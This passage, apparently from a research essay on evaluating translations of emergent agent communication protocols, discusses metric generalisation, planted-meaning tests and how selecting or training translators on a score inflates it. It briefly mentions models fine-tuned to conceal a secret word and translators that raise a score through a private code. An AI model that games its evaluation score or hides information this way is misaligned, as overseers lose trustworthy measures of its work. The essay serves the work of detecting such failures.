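Experience with human languages suggests that a metric's success on earlier data doesn't guarantee success on new data. COMET-22, one of the metrics in the 2025 WMT task, was trained on human ratings collected between 2017 and 2019. The 2025 task used harder texts and several new languages. Metrics trained this way had done well in recent years, but at the segment level they fell behind chrF, which only compares sequences of characters. The cause is uncertain. Lavie and colleagues also report poor agreement with people for languages with few resources,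 and a machine protocol has fewer resources than any of them.

The hardest case is an unknown protocol that signals something missing from the evaluator's list of possible states. In Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise games, the agents won without any objects to talk about. One of the known protocols should therefore convey something that has no name, such as which of two images has the larger value at one position in its list of numbers. Fluent captions should score no better than the context-only baseline on this protocol. If they score better, the score will also reward invented captions on an unknown protocol.

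An evaluator can also set the meaning of part of an unknown protocol. For example, a program could choose the first symbol of every message according to the target's color, while the agents develop the remaining symbols in training. If the score can't detect errors about color planted in the translations, it has failed on messages from the protocol under study. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the learned symbols may be harder to translate than the programmed one. Researchers have used the same principle to test verbalizers on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word.

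### Once translators are trained on the score

Validating a score on existing translations doesn't show that it can be trusted on translations that someone has selected or trained to score well. Suppose a translator writes 100 candidates for each message and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the chosen translation's score is 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its quality is only 1.8 above. Selection improves the translations in this example, but half of the apparent gain is error.

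Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking for WMT's 2025 translation competition may favor systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. The organizers based the official ranking on human evaluation instead.

Choosing translations by their score also concentrates the errors that the metric overlooks. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich used the metric COMET to choose among candidate translations, and the chosen ones were more likely to contain wrong names and numbers than those chosen with chrF. A translator of machine messages that learns from a score with a similar weakness will improve only on what the score can detect. If a private code can raise the score, further training may increase the score without improving the translation.

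An evaluator can guard against this by keeping at least one score out of training and selection, preferably one that works differently, such as questions answered by people. After training, the evaluator should plant new errors in the trained translator's own texts, because a judge that detected 81% of false claims in the old texts may detect fewer in the new ones. If the training score keeps rising while the reserved score stays flat, the evaluator should stop training and examine the translations whose training scores rose the most.
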